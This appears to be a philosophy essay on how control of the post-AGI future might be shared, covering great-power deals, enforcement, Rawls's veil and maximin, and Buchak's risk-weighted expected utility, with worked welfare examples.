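A deal is still possible when one side has linear values. At even odds in Forethought's model, the linear side needs just over 5,000 units, while the cautious side would accept anything above 100. Any split that gives the cautious side more than 100 and less than 5,000 therefore benefits both. Tomasik compares this to insurance, which works because customers are cautious about losses that barely affect the company.

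Deals of this kind can also concentrate resources. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who has linear values, and Bob, who has logarithmic ones. Each will own half of the world's resources, which will total either 200 units or 20 with equal probability. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if the total is 200, and she agrees to give him 8 if it is 20. Both gain by their own values. Annie's average holding rises from 55 units to 66, and Bob's gamble, which was worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units, is now worth a guaranteed 35.5. But if the total is 200, Annie ends up with 65% of the resources. If many cautious people made such trades with a few who were willing to gamble, a rich future could have very unequal ownership, even though everyone had agreed to the trades.

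### What trade adds

The table's linear row assumes that resources are all alike. But two people with linear values may want different resources, in which case sharing can be better than racing even for them. Tomasik imagines a race between one faction that wants to fill the universe with flourishing lives and another that wants to fill it with paperclips. The first mostly needs stars, for energy, while the second mostly needs planets, for iron and carbon.

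Suppose one faction gets 90% of its potential value from stars and 10% from planets, and another faction gets the reverse. A coin flip for everything gives each faction an expected 50% of its potential value, and so does splitting both resources equally. But if each faction takes all of the resource it prefers, each gets 90%.

Similar trades are possible between moral views. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a case in which one group turns the Milky Way into a utopia by common-sense standards while total utilitarians settle all other reachable galaxies, and both groups get nearly everything they want. Some groups could also use the same resources for both their goals. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society of very blissful and very wise beings.

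A single ruler who owns everything has no one to trade with, so trade is a reason to share control that doesn't depend on anyone's caution. This reason seems weakest where the argument from diminishing returns also fails, among people with linear values, who often want to use every resource in one very specific way. Two groups who both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Bargaining also allows extortion, since one group could threaten to do whatever another most abhors. According to the essay, even a small risk of groups carrying out such threats could cancel much of the gain from trade.

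### A veil that lifts

Real contenders learn more about their chances as AI develops, so Forethought argues that they should make a deal as early as possible, even if one is already ahead. If both sides reason well, they can't expect the odds to shift in a particular direction, because they would already have taken that into account. But the surplus from a deal falls more when the odds become more lopsided than it rises when they become more even. Suppose that the leader has an 80% chance of winning, and that news tomorrow is equally likely to move this to 90% or 70%. The surplus is 8,409 today and will be either 6,016 or 9,353 tomorrow, an average of 7,685.

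Who benefits from waiting depends on how the two sides would divide the surplus. If they always divide it evenly, the leader has some reason to wait, while the weaker side wants to sign quickly. Forethought argues that the weaker side can offer the leader better terms today and both will still be better off.

However, the fall in the surplus exaggerates how much the two sides lose by waiting. The surplus measures what they lose if they never make a deal, but they might still make one tomorrow. If they divide tomorrow's surplus evenly, the leader will get either 6,989 or 5,308 units, and the weaker side will get 3,011 or 4,692. The leader would accept a guaranteed 6,091 today instead of that gamble, and the weaker side would accept 3,759. These add up to 9,850, so signing today saves the two sides only about 150 of the 10,000 units. The bigger danger is that tomorrow's news ends the contest,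 because the winner would then have no reason to sign. The urgency of a deal therefore depends mostly on whether one side could pull decisively ahead in a single jump, and on whether anyone would see it coming.

The two sides may also disagree about their odds of winning. Tomasik mentions this as one possible reason why rivals fight instead of compromising, and adds that each side might have an incentive to deceive the other about its strength. In the logarithmic model, each side would still rather have half even if each thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, which can't be true of both. If value instead rises with the square root of resources, an equal split fails as soon as each side puts its own chances above about 70%.

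### Keeping the deal after one side pulls ahead

No higher authority can enforce a treaty between two great powers. States usually keep their promises partly to avoid sanctions and a bad reputation, but a power that could dominate the world by breaking its word would worry about neither. Forethought discusses several ways around this problem.

The two powers could grow in step, each watching the other and responding to small violations before they become large ones. This works if each can see what the other is doing, if no single violation is decisive, and if both care enough about the future. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on similar conditions. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both countries would remain vulnerable to retaliation. Forethought worries that one power might develop a decisive technology in secret, leaving the other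 with nothing to respond to.

The two sides could instead start with a short agreement and renegotiate it later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica would turn out to be. But a short agreement gives both sides a reason to race for a strong position before the next negotiation, because whoever is ahead by then will get better terms.

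Advanced AI might also help powers bind themselves to an agreement. Each could install AI systems that would retaliate against violations, or that would damage its own economy or army if it broke the agreement. But each would have to verify that the other's system worked as described. *Law-Following AI 3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI agents willing to break the law would make it harder for leading nations to make credible promises about what they will do after AGI.

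Finally, the two powers could build a joint military force under AI control, strong enough to stop either from breaking the deal. Forethought notes that in the past, any world police force that strong would have become the most valuable thing in the world to capture. It suggests that AI systems both sides had designed together might resist capture. One reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper on the same forum, went further and proposed that the United States and China build a single superintelligence together, with goals both accept. Another reader replied that if the two were willing to cooperate this closely, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to do so safely.

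A force that can overpower both powers could itself become the sole ruler. Whether it counts as shared control depends on who can change its instructions and whether it follows them. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some combination of these methods could work, but acknowledges that political leaders may find the most promising ones too strange to trust.

A deal can be worth signing even if it might fail. In Forethought's model at even odds, suppose one side pessimistically expects to be left with 1 unit if the deal breaks down. An equal split has a value of 3.7 to that side if the deal holds, and racing has an expected value of 2. The split is better if the deal has more than about a 54% chance of holding. A leader with an 80% chance of winning the race would need to be about 87% sure that the deal would hold. So as one side pulls ahead, it needs more trust to sign a deal, and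 the other side has less reason to trust the leader.

### Signing before people understand what they give up

People who make an early deal are making an enormous decision while they know very little. Forethought is more concerned about people who later realise that they reasoned badly than about people who only regret losing a bet. Someone might sell their claim to future resources because they can't imagine needing more than they have now, and later think of many things they could have done with it. If AI has replaced human labour by then, they may never be able to earn it back.

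Forethought's example is Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers that represented a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about shares and were struggling with very high inflation, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small number of insiders became extremely wealthy. An equal division of the future might not stay equal by itself either.

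The paper suggests that society could require people to show that they understand a deal before signing it, let courts and trusted AI systems cancel deals that were clearly foolish when made, or stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Forethought concedes that none of these safeguards is foolproof and that some would also block good deals, but it would still rather gradually allow some deals than ban them all. The inalienable rights that Bostrom and colleagues suggest would, in effect, set the cap at zero for whatever they protect. For basic control over one's own life, this seems better than a test of understanding, because some people would pass the test and still regret what they signed.

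These safeguards suit deals between private individuals, who live under a common legal system. No court can cancel a treaty between two great powers because one of them was foolish to sign it. But a treaty that divides resources equally is less risky for each side than selling a claim cheaply, because each gets half of the resources however the race would have gone. Its main drawback is that it may bind later generations to terms they dislike. Waiting would reduce that risk, since the negotiators would understand more, but it only makes sense if the contest is unlikely to end suddenly in the meantime.

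### People outside the bargain

Forethought's model treats the United States and China as single decision-makers, each with one set of preferences. It doesn't cover how either country would divide its 5,000 units among its own people, and it leaves out the roughly six billion people who live in neither country. If each country had a single ruler, a successful treaty would leave two people ruling the world.

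This kind of bargain also gives more to parties with more power, which Tomasik accepts and sees no way around. In the model, a party with a one-in-a-million chance of winning would accept anything above about 1 unit, which is what it expects to get without a deal. The diminishing returns that make a strong contender willing to share also mean that weak ones will settle for very little. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the girl in the Azerbaijani village, who isn't a contender, is owed a share of the benefits because she bears some of the risk. But that is an appeal to fairness, and a purely self-interested contender could ignore it.

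Forethought gives reasons why outsiders should welcome a deal between great powers. One ruler could impose narrow values that nobody could escape, whereas two systems allow comparison, competition and trade between people with different moral views. Someone unsure which values are right should also prefer a future with several sets of values to a bet on one.

How much this helps an ordinary person depends on whether they can move. Suppose the running example's odds and welfare levels apply to each ruler, and each turns out good or bad independently of the other. If nobody can leave, each subject still has a 70% chance of a good ruler, so their expected welfare is 66, the same as with one ruler. The chance that everyone on Earth lives under a tyrant falls from 30% to 9%, but the chance that somebody does rises from 30% to 51%.

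If people can move freely to whichever ruler is better, each has a 91% chance of living under a good one, and expected welfare rises to about 83, well above the 60 under shared control in the running example. But this depends on a right to leave, which neither ruler has much reason to put in the treaty. The people who would want that right most, those living under the worse ruler, take no part in the negotiations.

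## Rawls's veil: secure the worst position

Rawls's original position gives a say to people who would live under the worse of two rulers, although they have none in a real negotiation. Rawls thought that people in the original position would first make sure that even the worst position in society was a decent one. With the running example's numbers, that means choosing shared control. But his case combines a cautious rule for choosing under uncertainty with a claim that certain liberties must not be traded for other benefits. The rule and the claim give different answers when a ruler can guarantee everyone slightly more welfare than shared control would.

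### What the parties know and what they divide

Rawls's parties don't know how rich their society is, what happened in its past, or how they feel about taking risks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls came to describe them as trustees, each looking after a citizen they know almost nothing about.

Harsanyi's observer knows far more, including everyone's circumstances and desires, and lacks only the knowledge of which person she is. Rawls deliberately excluded desires because people form them under existing institutions, so principles designed to satisfy them can inherit the institutions' faults. The Encyclopedia gives the example of laws that take account of racial prejudices cultivated by a segregated society. A ruler with advanced AI could probably shape people's desires much more thoroughly. If every subject learned to want only what the ruler provided, an observer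 who judged by satisfied desires would rate this world very highly.

Rawls's parties divide what he calls primary goods, which are useful for almost any plan of life, rather than welfare. These goods include basic liberties, opportunities, money, the powers that come with official positions, and the "social bases of self-respect", meaning institutions that help people feel that they and their plans matter. Each trustee wants their citizen to have enough of these goods to work out and pursue their own idea of a good life, and to understand and act on principles of justice. The running example's 60, 90 and 10 are levels of welfare, which is enough to show how Rawls's cautious rule works, but the parties would find them incomplete because they leave out facts such as who has a vote.

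The parties choose from a list of principles, comparing them two at a time. Rawls's own proposal on the list has two principles. The first gives everyone the same full set of basic liberties, including freedom of conscience, speech and association, the protection of the law and an equal say in politics. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they come with positions that everyone has a fair opportunity to reach, and only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls calls this last requirement the difference principle. The first principle takes priority over the second.

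Rawls also requires principles of justice to be general, which means they can't contain proper names or descriptions rigged to pick out a particular person. This excludes "Ann shall rule." "Whoever first builds superintelligence shall rule" is harder to exclude, since nobody behind the veil can tell who that would be, so the parties need some further reason to reject it.

### Maximin and its three conditions

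A chooser who follows maximin compares only the worst outcomes. In the running example these are 60 under shared control and 10 under one ruler, so the chooser picks shared control. The probability of a good ruler doesn't matter unless it is 100%. Even at 99%, when one ruler would give an expected welfare of 89.2, the chooser would still pick shared control. Raising welfare under a good ruler from 90 to 9,000 wouldn't change the choice either.

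Harsanyi's 1975 paper shows how badly this rule works in ordinary life. Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers, a dull, poorly paid one there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you would have to fly, with a tiny chance of dying in a crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, and death is worse than a dull job, so someone who followed it would have to stay in New York however safe flying was, and for the same reason could never cross a street.

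In Rawls's own example, one option pays either nothing or n dollars, and the other pays either 1/n dollars or one dollar. If n is 1,000, someone who follows maximin gives up a chance of $1,000 to avoid losing a tenth of a cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that taking the second option would be sensible if you needed exactly 1/n dollars to save your life.

Rawls (2001), in *Justice as Fairness*, agrees with Harsanyi that maximin would be "simply irrational" as a rule for all decisions. He says he never proposed it as one. He thinks it is a useful rule of thumb when three conditions hold, which he takes from the economist William Fellner:

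- The parties have no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
- The option with the best worst outcome guarantees something satisfactory, so they don't care much about doing better.
- The other options have worst outcomes that they could not accept.

Rawls argues that the parties behind the veil lack reliable probabilities. He counts a probability as well founded only if it rests on established facts or well-supported beliefs about the world. The parties know that their society is capable of sustaining a democracy, but not whether its people want one. Rawls says that Germany between 1870 and 1945 had the economy, technology and educated citizens for democracy but lacked the political will. There have been more dictatorships and aristocracies than democracies in history, but Rawls doubts that anyone could derive probabilities from this fact.

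Lasting control of AI seems to fit this condition well. Nobody has ever observed a ruler who didn't depend on human supporters, so the record of past rulers is a poor guide. The running example's 70% has no evidence behind it. Assuming an equal chance of being each person doesn't supply the missing probabilities either. Weithman (2025) points out in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that the parties would also have to know how many people would end up in each social class under each principle, and he argues that for some principles nobody could know this. With a single ruler, the parties would need to know how many people he would favour and how many he would persecute.

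However, we can know something without having precise odds. We have reason to expect people who seize power to rule badly, and knowing about a particular candidate in advance would help too. Rawls gives the condition only a minor role, partly to avoid difficult questions about what probability is, and rests his case mostly on the other two conditions.

**A satisfactory guarantee.** The level Rawls has in mind is the position of the least advantaged people in a society that follows his two principles. Many forms of shared control wouldn't guarantee this. A treaty that divided the world between two dictators would share control, but their subjects would have no secure liberties. So the condition supports only forms of shared control that protect individual liberties and provide a decent minimum. The guarantee must also hold in practice, and shared control might lead to disasters of its own.

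The parties must also care little about doing better than the guarantee. This is easier to believe about a somewhat higher income than about everything a very good ruler might achieve with advanced AI. If a single ruler would cure diseases that people would still die of under shared control, the difference between 60 and 90 would matter a great deal to the sick.

**Intolerable alternatives.** Rawls's main target here is average utilitarianism. He thinks it is unacceptable even if it wouldn't lead to slavery, because a large majority might sometimes gain more from limiting the political and religious freedom of a small minority than the minority would lose. Harsanyi tried to block such cases by excluding malice, envy and other antisocial preferences from the calculation. Rawls replies that a utilitarian who does this must explain why some satisfactions count for nothing, and he suspects that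 the exclusion relies on an unstated theory of rights.

The condition plainly holds for the option of one ruler in the running example, because the bad outcome is a permanent tyranny. Maximin therefore seems most defensible when the parties have only a vague idea of the odds, shared control is secure and reasonably good, and nobody could ever remove a bad ruler. If the parties knew the chance of a bad ruler was one in a billion, refusing the gamble would look much more like staying in New York.

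### Whether this is just fear of risk

One objection is that the parties are obsessively afraid of uncertainty. Rawls answers that they are cautious because they act as trustees, and a trustee shouldn't gamble with someone else's basic rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the choice to buying health or home insurance, which people do without being unusually timid. Even a citizen who loved gambling would want protection, because they might otherwise be born into a repressive society that never let them gamble.

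Rawls considers in detail the objection that a utilitarian can describe the same caution as ordinary expected utility. If everyone's utility rises steeply with their circumstances up to the level that his two principles guarantee and is nearly flat above it, the parties gain little by doing better than the guarantee and lose a lot by falling below it. Parties who maximise expected utility will then act almost exactly as if they were following maximin.

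In the running example, suppose the bend is at 60 and a point of welfare above 60 is worth s times as much as a point below it. A good ruler then adds 30s and a bad one takes away 50, so the break-even probability of a good ruler is 50 / (50 + 30s).

| Value of a point above 60, compared with a point below | Break-even probability of a good ruler |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 76.9% |
| 0.1 | 94.3% |
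| 0.01 | 99.4% |

Rawls accepts that someone could draw such a curve, but he thinks this is trivial, because any view about justice can be written as maximising a function built to fit it. He would base the curve on a view about what free and equal citizens need, whereas Harsanyi bases it on what people actually prefer. So a survey showing that most people would happily take the gamble would be evidence against a steep bend on Harsanyi's account but not on Rawls's.

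The objection still succeeds in one respect. If the bend explains the parties' caution, they don't need a special rule. They only need to believe that gains above a decent life are small compared with losses below it, and someone who doesn't believe this has no reason to follow maximin.

### A ruler who guarantees everyone 61

Suppose that a ruler could guarantee everyone a welfare of 61, while shared control still gives everyone 60. Someone applying maximin to welfare would choose the ruler, and so would any of Harsanyi's observers, however cautious, since a certain 61 is better than a certain 60. Caution about welfare is therefore a reason to object to the chance of a bad ruler, but not to having one ruler as such.

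To make the case as favourable to the ruler as possible, suppose he also runs fair courts and leaves people free to worship, speak and associate as they like. His subjects lack only political liberty. Porter and Gibbons explain in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that this includes an equal right to vote and equal access to public office. Rawls's parties would still refuse, even if the ruler offered 90 instead of 61, because Rawls allows limits on a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties, never for a larger total of social and economic advantages.

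A defender of the ruler can reply that the 61 already includes how much people mind losing their vote, so if they are still better off, they have no complaint. Rawls answers that some interests can't be traded for any amount of comfort. His clearest example is religious belief. He says that someone who would risk their freedom to practise their religion for a chance of greater wealth doesn't understand what it is to hold a religious conviction.

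This example doesn't quite fit the case, because the ruler leaves religion alone. Rawls has other reasons for protecting the vote. He argues that political liberty lets people exercise their sense of justice by judging and changing their institutions. He also argues that it supports self-respect, because citizens don't have to depend passively on others to defend their rights. This second argument is weaker under a single ruler, because billions of people would be equally passive. Having no vote would lower their status relative to the ruler, but not relative to their neighbours.

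The strongest reason seems to be that the subjects would keep their other liberties only as long as the ruler allowed it. Rawls wants a constitution to settle the basic liberties once and for all, so that no party can hope to reopen the question when it becomes stronger. A ruler with lasting control could reopen it at any time. If others could hold him to his promise of 61, he wouldn't have sole control, and if nobody could, the promise would only be a prediction about his behaviour. An AI system that enforced the promise against him might be an exception, but it would then be a kind of constitution, and the subjects would want a say in what it enforced.

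Rawls gives liberty priority only under reasonably favourable conditions, and he puts meeting basic needs ahead of it, since starving people can't make much use of a vote. When conditions are too poor for this priority to hold, he falls back on a more general principle that allows unequal shares of any social good, including liberty, if the inequality benefits the least favoured. So if shared control left people destitute and a ruler could reliably give them good lives, his theory might allow the ruler. Porter and Gibbons argue that the risk of extinction or permanent oppression also gives the parties some reason not to insist on democracy.

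Rawls doesn't claim to have proved the priority of political liberty. When an opponent thinks that any interest can be traded for enough of something else, Rawls says the two have reached an impasse. He suggests looking for counterexamples, and trusting the priority as long as a careful search finds none. The 61 case may be a counterexample. Many people may feel that one point of welfare isn't worth giving up a vote for. Fewer would feel the same about 30 points, and those who would give up the vote for 30 points value political liberty highly but don't give it priority.

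### The strains of commitment

Harsanyi's observer makes a choice, while Rawls's parties make an agreement, and Rawls thinks people can sensibly choose some things that they can't honestly agree to. Someone who makes a risky choice can plan to do whatever they can to recover if it goes badly, but someone who makes an agreement has promised to accept the result. Because the parties' agreement on the basic principles of their society is permanent, each has to ask whether the citizen they represent could keep the promise in any position they might end up in. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping it the strains of commitment.

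He adds that nobody could later plead ignorance or surprise. The parties knew that things might turn out badly, and the veil treated everyone alike, so a subject of a tyrant would have to accept the tyranny as the fair result of a fair procedure and support it willingly. Hardly anyone could do this. The subject would resist, or at least want to, so a trustee who had agreed to the gamble on the subject's behalf would have made a promise they couldn't expect the subject to keep.

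This argument relies partly on a prediction that societies founded on promises like this will be unstable, because the losers won't support them. Advanced AI weakens that prediction, since a ruler with a loyal automated army doesn't need anyone's support, and the losers' resentment might never threaten him. But Rawls also wants people to uphold their institutions because they think them just, and a society that lasts only because resistance is hopeless fails this test. For him, the durability of such a regime is another reason not to risk it.

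The strains of commitment are lighter when people can undo a choice. Suppose that people could remove a bad ruler after five years and return to shared control. If the welfare of a life is the average over its years, someone who lived through all this in a 50-year life would have a welfare of

(5 × 10 + 45 × 60) / 50 = 55.

The expected welfare of the gamble would rise from 66 to 79.5. Someone who applied maximin mechanically would still refuse it, since 55 is less than 60. Rawls would have no reason to apply maximin here, because a life at 55 is hardly intolerable, so his third condition fails. He could still object to five years without political liberty, but people would find it much less of a strain to keep their promise. His case against one ruler therefore depends heavily on the ruler's control being permanent.

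A good ruler's subjects would face some strain too, since they would have promised never to ask for a say, whatever they or their children came to believe. Shared control would also strain people who think their own religion or ideology should govern everyone, because they would have to promise to live with a compromise forever. Rawls would reply that their freedom to practise their beliefs would be safe, which they couldn't count on under somebody else's rule.

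### Liberties and wealth need separate arguments

Economists use "maximin" both for the rule about choosing under uncertainty and for the difference principle, which tells a society to make its worst-off members as well off as possible. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls said the two are very different and defended the difference principle without using the rule. One of his reasons was that working out which policies help the worst-off group is easier than estimating everybody's utility. He also said that the difference principle applies to society's main institutions, not to small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients.

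Harsanyi's 1975 paper describes a doctor with one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi objected that Rawls's principle would give the drug to the second patient, who is worse off. He added that a government allocating medical resources could face the same choice, so the objection isn't limited to small-scale cases. That seems right, and the difference principle looks implausible when a tiny gain for the worst off requires large losses for everyone else.

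In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls divides his argument into two parts. In the first, he compares his two principles with the principle of average utility alone. He uses the three conditions for maximin here and considers the result quite conclusive, mostly because his principles protect the basic liberties. In the second, he compares them with restricted utility, which keeps the basic liberties and fair opportunities but replaces the difference principle with average utility subject to a guaranteed minimum.

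Rawls doesn't use maximin in the second comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* explains that the third condition for using it fails, because nobody faces an intolerable outcome under a rival that protects their liberties and guarantees them an adequate minimum. Rawls relies instead on ideas such as reciprocity, which holds that the better off should gain only in ways that also benefit the worse off. He concedes that this comparison depends on a more delicate balance of reasons. Harsanyi and the economist Kenneth Arrow had taken him to base the difference principle on a great aversion to uncertainty, which he says would be a very weak argument.

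Suppose a society under shared control must choose how to divide the wealth that AI produces. One plan gives everyone 60 on an index of primary goods. Another gives 90% of people 80 and the remaining 10% 50, for an average of 77. If the guaranteed minimum is set at 50, a supporter of restricted utility prefers the second plan, and a supporter of the difference principle prefers the first. If life at 50 is decent, it's hard to see why fear of the worst position should decide the choice.

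Reciprocity may not justify the difference principle either. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) argues that Rawls's case from reciprocity depends on taking a series of unequal divisions, each better for everyone than equality, in an order Rawls can't justify. Otsuka says a natural repair leads to restricted utility instead.

A minimum can also apply to welfare alone, without protecting liberties. The table compares this weaker rule with the others. The middle column adds a case in which some safeguard stops a bad ruler from pushing anyone below 50, so the gamble has an expected welfare of 78. Shared control gives everyone 60 in every case.

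| Rule | Running example | Bad ruler can't go below 50 | Ruler guarantees 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | One ruler | One ruler | One ruler |
| Highest average welfare, with a minimum of 50 | Shared control | One ruler | One ruler |
| Maximin on welfare | Shared control | Shared control | One ruler |
| Restricted utility, which protects equal basic liberties | Shared control | Shared control | Shared control |
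| Rawls's two principles | Shared control | Shared control | Shared control |

The last two rows are identical, so someone who rejects the difference principle can still accept everything Rawls implies about political control. The verdicts depend on whether the equal liberties come first. When they don't, as in the second row, the level of the minimum also matters. If it were 55 instead of 50, a supporter of that row's rule would reject the safeguarded ruler too.

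### Gabriel's veil for AI

Rawls wrote about the basic institutions of a society, and lasting control of AI could become one of them. Gabriel (2020), a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, applies the veil to the technology itself in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He argues that because people reasonably disagree about morality, building AI around a single moral theory, even a true one, would impose it on people who don't accept it, and that with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles and discusses three: the veil, existing agreement on human rights, and methods of combining people's views, such as voting.

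Gabriel asks which principles people would choose for AI if they didn't know who they were or what they believed. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, with less risk of accidents and misuse, and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He suggests more tentatively that they would want humans to be able to control AI, both for safety and because they value their own freedom. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. The strongest form of this principle would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off, so an AI system that did nothing for the world's poorest people could not count as aligned with human values.

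He leaves open how autonomous the AI would be and whether it would be a personal assistant, a service sold by a company or a part of public systems such as health care and education. He expects people behind the veil to choose different principles for each kind of AI, just as they would for individuals, companies and states. He also doesn't ask how many people should hold control. A ruler who used a safe and obedient AI to guarantee everyone 61 could satisfy most of his suggestions, including the one about the least well off, if no other arrangement did more for them.

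Human control is the exception, and it depends on whose control people would want. If they want it for safety, one competent human might be enough. But Gabriel's other reason is that everyone behind the veil knows they will have a life of their own to lead, and they wouldn't protect that by giving all control to someone else.

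## Buchak's veil: give extra weight to worse outcomes

Harsanyi's risk-neutral observer accepts a single ruler once the chance of a good one reaches 62.5%, while someone who follows maximin still refuses at 99%. Many people would find the observer too bold and the follower of maximin too timid. Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, allows any position in between. The chooser counts every outcome but may give the worse ones more weight than their probabilities alone would give them. With the weights Buchak uses to illustrate risk aversion, the chooser picks shared control in the running example. Deciding how much extra weight is right when the choice affects everyone is harder, and Buchak's answer relies on a principle about taking risks for strangers.

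### Counting gains from the bottom up

You can also work out an expected utility by starting from the worst outcome, since you are certain to do at least that well, and adding each further gain multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Under Policy X, the unequal society from the first section, you are sure of a life worth 1, with an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of another 2 on top, and a 1% chance of a final 1:

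1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

This is the same answer as before. Buchak makes one change, which is to put each probability through a *risk function*, r, before multiplying. If the outcomes are u₁, u₂, … uₙ, ordered from worst to best, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ, then the risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

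With r(p) = p², a gain you have an 80% chance of getting counts for 0.64 of its size, a 30% chance counts for 0.09, and a 1% chance for 0.0001. Policy X then scores 1 + 1.92 + 0.18 + 0.0001, or about 3.1, as given in the first section.

The risk function must satisfy r(0) = 0, because an impossible gain counts for nothing, and r(1) = 1, because a certain gain counts in full. It must never fall as the probability rises, and perhaps it should have no sudden jumps. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is 0 for every probability below 1, only the guaranteed minimum counts, and the rule becomes maximin. A person who gives extra weight to better outcomes might use r(p) = √p, which counts unlikely gains for more than their probability and gives Policy X a score of 4.88.

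In the running example, one ruler guarantees everyone at least 10 and offers a 70% chance of 80 more. With r(p) = p², that is worth

10 + 0.49 × 80 = 49.2,

well below the 60 under shared control. The chooser still believes that the ruler has a 70% chance of being good. She isn't pessimistic about the odds, but she gives 51% of the weight to an outcome with a 30% probability. The economist John Quiggin had earlier proposed a theory with essentially the same formula, in which the weights stand for optimistic or pessimistic beliefs. Buchak objects to that reading because mistaken beliefs about probability would have no place behind the veil.

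Buchak thinks a person's values and beliefs alone don't determine what a gamble is worth to them. They also need a view about how far a better result in one possible future makes up for a worse result in another. One can think of this as fairness among the people one might turn out to be, or as a balance between prudence and boldness. Averaging is one way to strike the balance, and she sees no special reason to prefer it.

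### Caution that no utility curve can capture

Harsanyi's observers could be cautious too, but only if their utility functions were curved. Buchak's observers are cautious because they give extra weight to worse outcomes, which is also different from diminishing returns. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) gives the example of a patient who values every remaining year of life equally. One treatment would certainly shorten her life by two years, and another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise wouldn't shorten it at all. The risky treatment loses fewer years on average (1.8), but choosing the safe one seems perfectly sensible. Diminishing returns can't explain that choice, because she values each year equally.

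Buchak's rule can recommend the safe treatment even if the patient's utility is linear in years of life. If she has 20 years left, the safe treatment leaves her 18 years, and with r(p) = p² the risky one is worth 2 + 0.81 × 18, or about 16.6 years.

There are also choices that no utility curve can explain. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known examples in 1953, using money prizes. The version below instead uses the welfare levels from the running example.

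| Situation | Cautious option | Bold option |
|---|---|---|
| A decent life is almost certain | 60 for certain | 89% chance of 60, 10% chance of 90, 1% chance of 10 |
| A bad life is likely | 11% chance of 60, 89% chance of 10 | 10% chance of 90, 90% chance of 10 |

Many people would choose the cautious option when a decent life is almost certain, because it removes the last 1% chance of disaster. When a bad life is likely whatever they do, they would rather have a 10% chance of 90 than an 11% chance of 60. But the two rows differ only in that an 89% chance of 60, common to both options, has become an 89% chance of 10. Under expected utility theory, whatever the options have in common cancels out. Both rows then compare an 11% chance of 60 with a 10% chance of 90 and a 1% chance of 10, so the chooser must be cautious in both or bold in both, whatever the shape of her utility curve.

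With r(p) = p², the bold option scores about 59.3 and the alternative 60 when a decent life is almost certain. When a bad life is likely, the bold option scores about 10.8 and the alternative 10.6. So Buchak's chooser rejects the bold option in the first case and takes it in the second, as many people do.

Buchak's theory violates the independence axiom, which can be a serious problem. Suppose there is a 60% chance that advanced AI turns out so well that everyone reaches 90 no matter who controls it. The choice between one ruler and shared control matters only in the other 40% of cases. With r(p) = p², shared control scores 60 + 0.36 × 30 = 70.8. One ruler gives an 88% chance of 90 overall, and scores 10 + 0.7744 × 80, or about 72. The chooser would pick one ruler in advance, although she would reject one ruler if she knew that the choice mattered. A defender of independence will say that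 she should decide only on the cases where her choice makes a difference. Buchak would reply that how much a bad outcome matters depends on what else might happen, which is also why the Allais choices seem reasonable. But it is uncomfortable to back a permanent ruler partly because his rule may turn out not to matter. Thoma notes that philosophers also dispute whether Buchak's theory explains the Allais choices.

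### How cautious is cautious enough?

One ruler and shared control tie when 10 + r(p) × 80 = 60, which means r(p) = 0.625. For a risk function of the form pᵏ, a larger k means more caution. At a 70% chance of a good ruler, the tie occurs when 0.7ᵏ = 0.625, so k is about 1.32. Shared control ranks higher for any larger k.

Since few people know their own value of k, the second column of the table below expresses it as the certain level of welfare that the chooser would find exactly as good as a coin flip between 0 and 100.

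| Risk function | Coin flip between 0 and 100 is worth | One ruler, at a 70% chance of a good one | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| √p (risk-seeking) | 71 | 76.9 | 0.39 |
| p (expected utility) | 50 | 66 | 0.625 |
| p^1.32 | 40 | 60 | 0.70 |
| p² | 25 | 49.2 | 0.79 |
| p³ | 12.5 | 37.4 | 0.85 |
| p¹⁰ | 0.1 | 12.3 | 0.95 |
| 0 unless p = 1 (maximin) | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Mild caution is enough to reject one ruler who has a 70% chance of being good. Someone who would accept a certain life at 40 in place of the coin flip is already on the borderline. To reject one ruler at a 90% chance, k would have to be about 4.5, and the chooser would swap the coin flip for a certain life at 4.5. That looks excessive, though perhaps not to everyone. At 99%, k would have to be about 47, which is almost the same as maximin.

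Unlike someone who follows maximin, Buchak's chooser also cares how good a good ruler would be. With r(p) = p² and a 70% chance of a good ruler, she would accept one ruler if the good outcome were worth more than about 112 instead of 90, or if a safeguard stopped a bad ruler from pushing anyone below about 31. She would also take Harsanyi's flight to Chicago, because a one-in-a-million risk of a crash only lowers the weight she gives to landing safely from 0.999999 to 0.999998, which doesn't change her choice.

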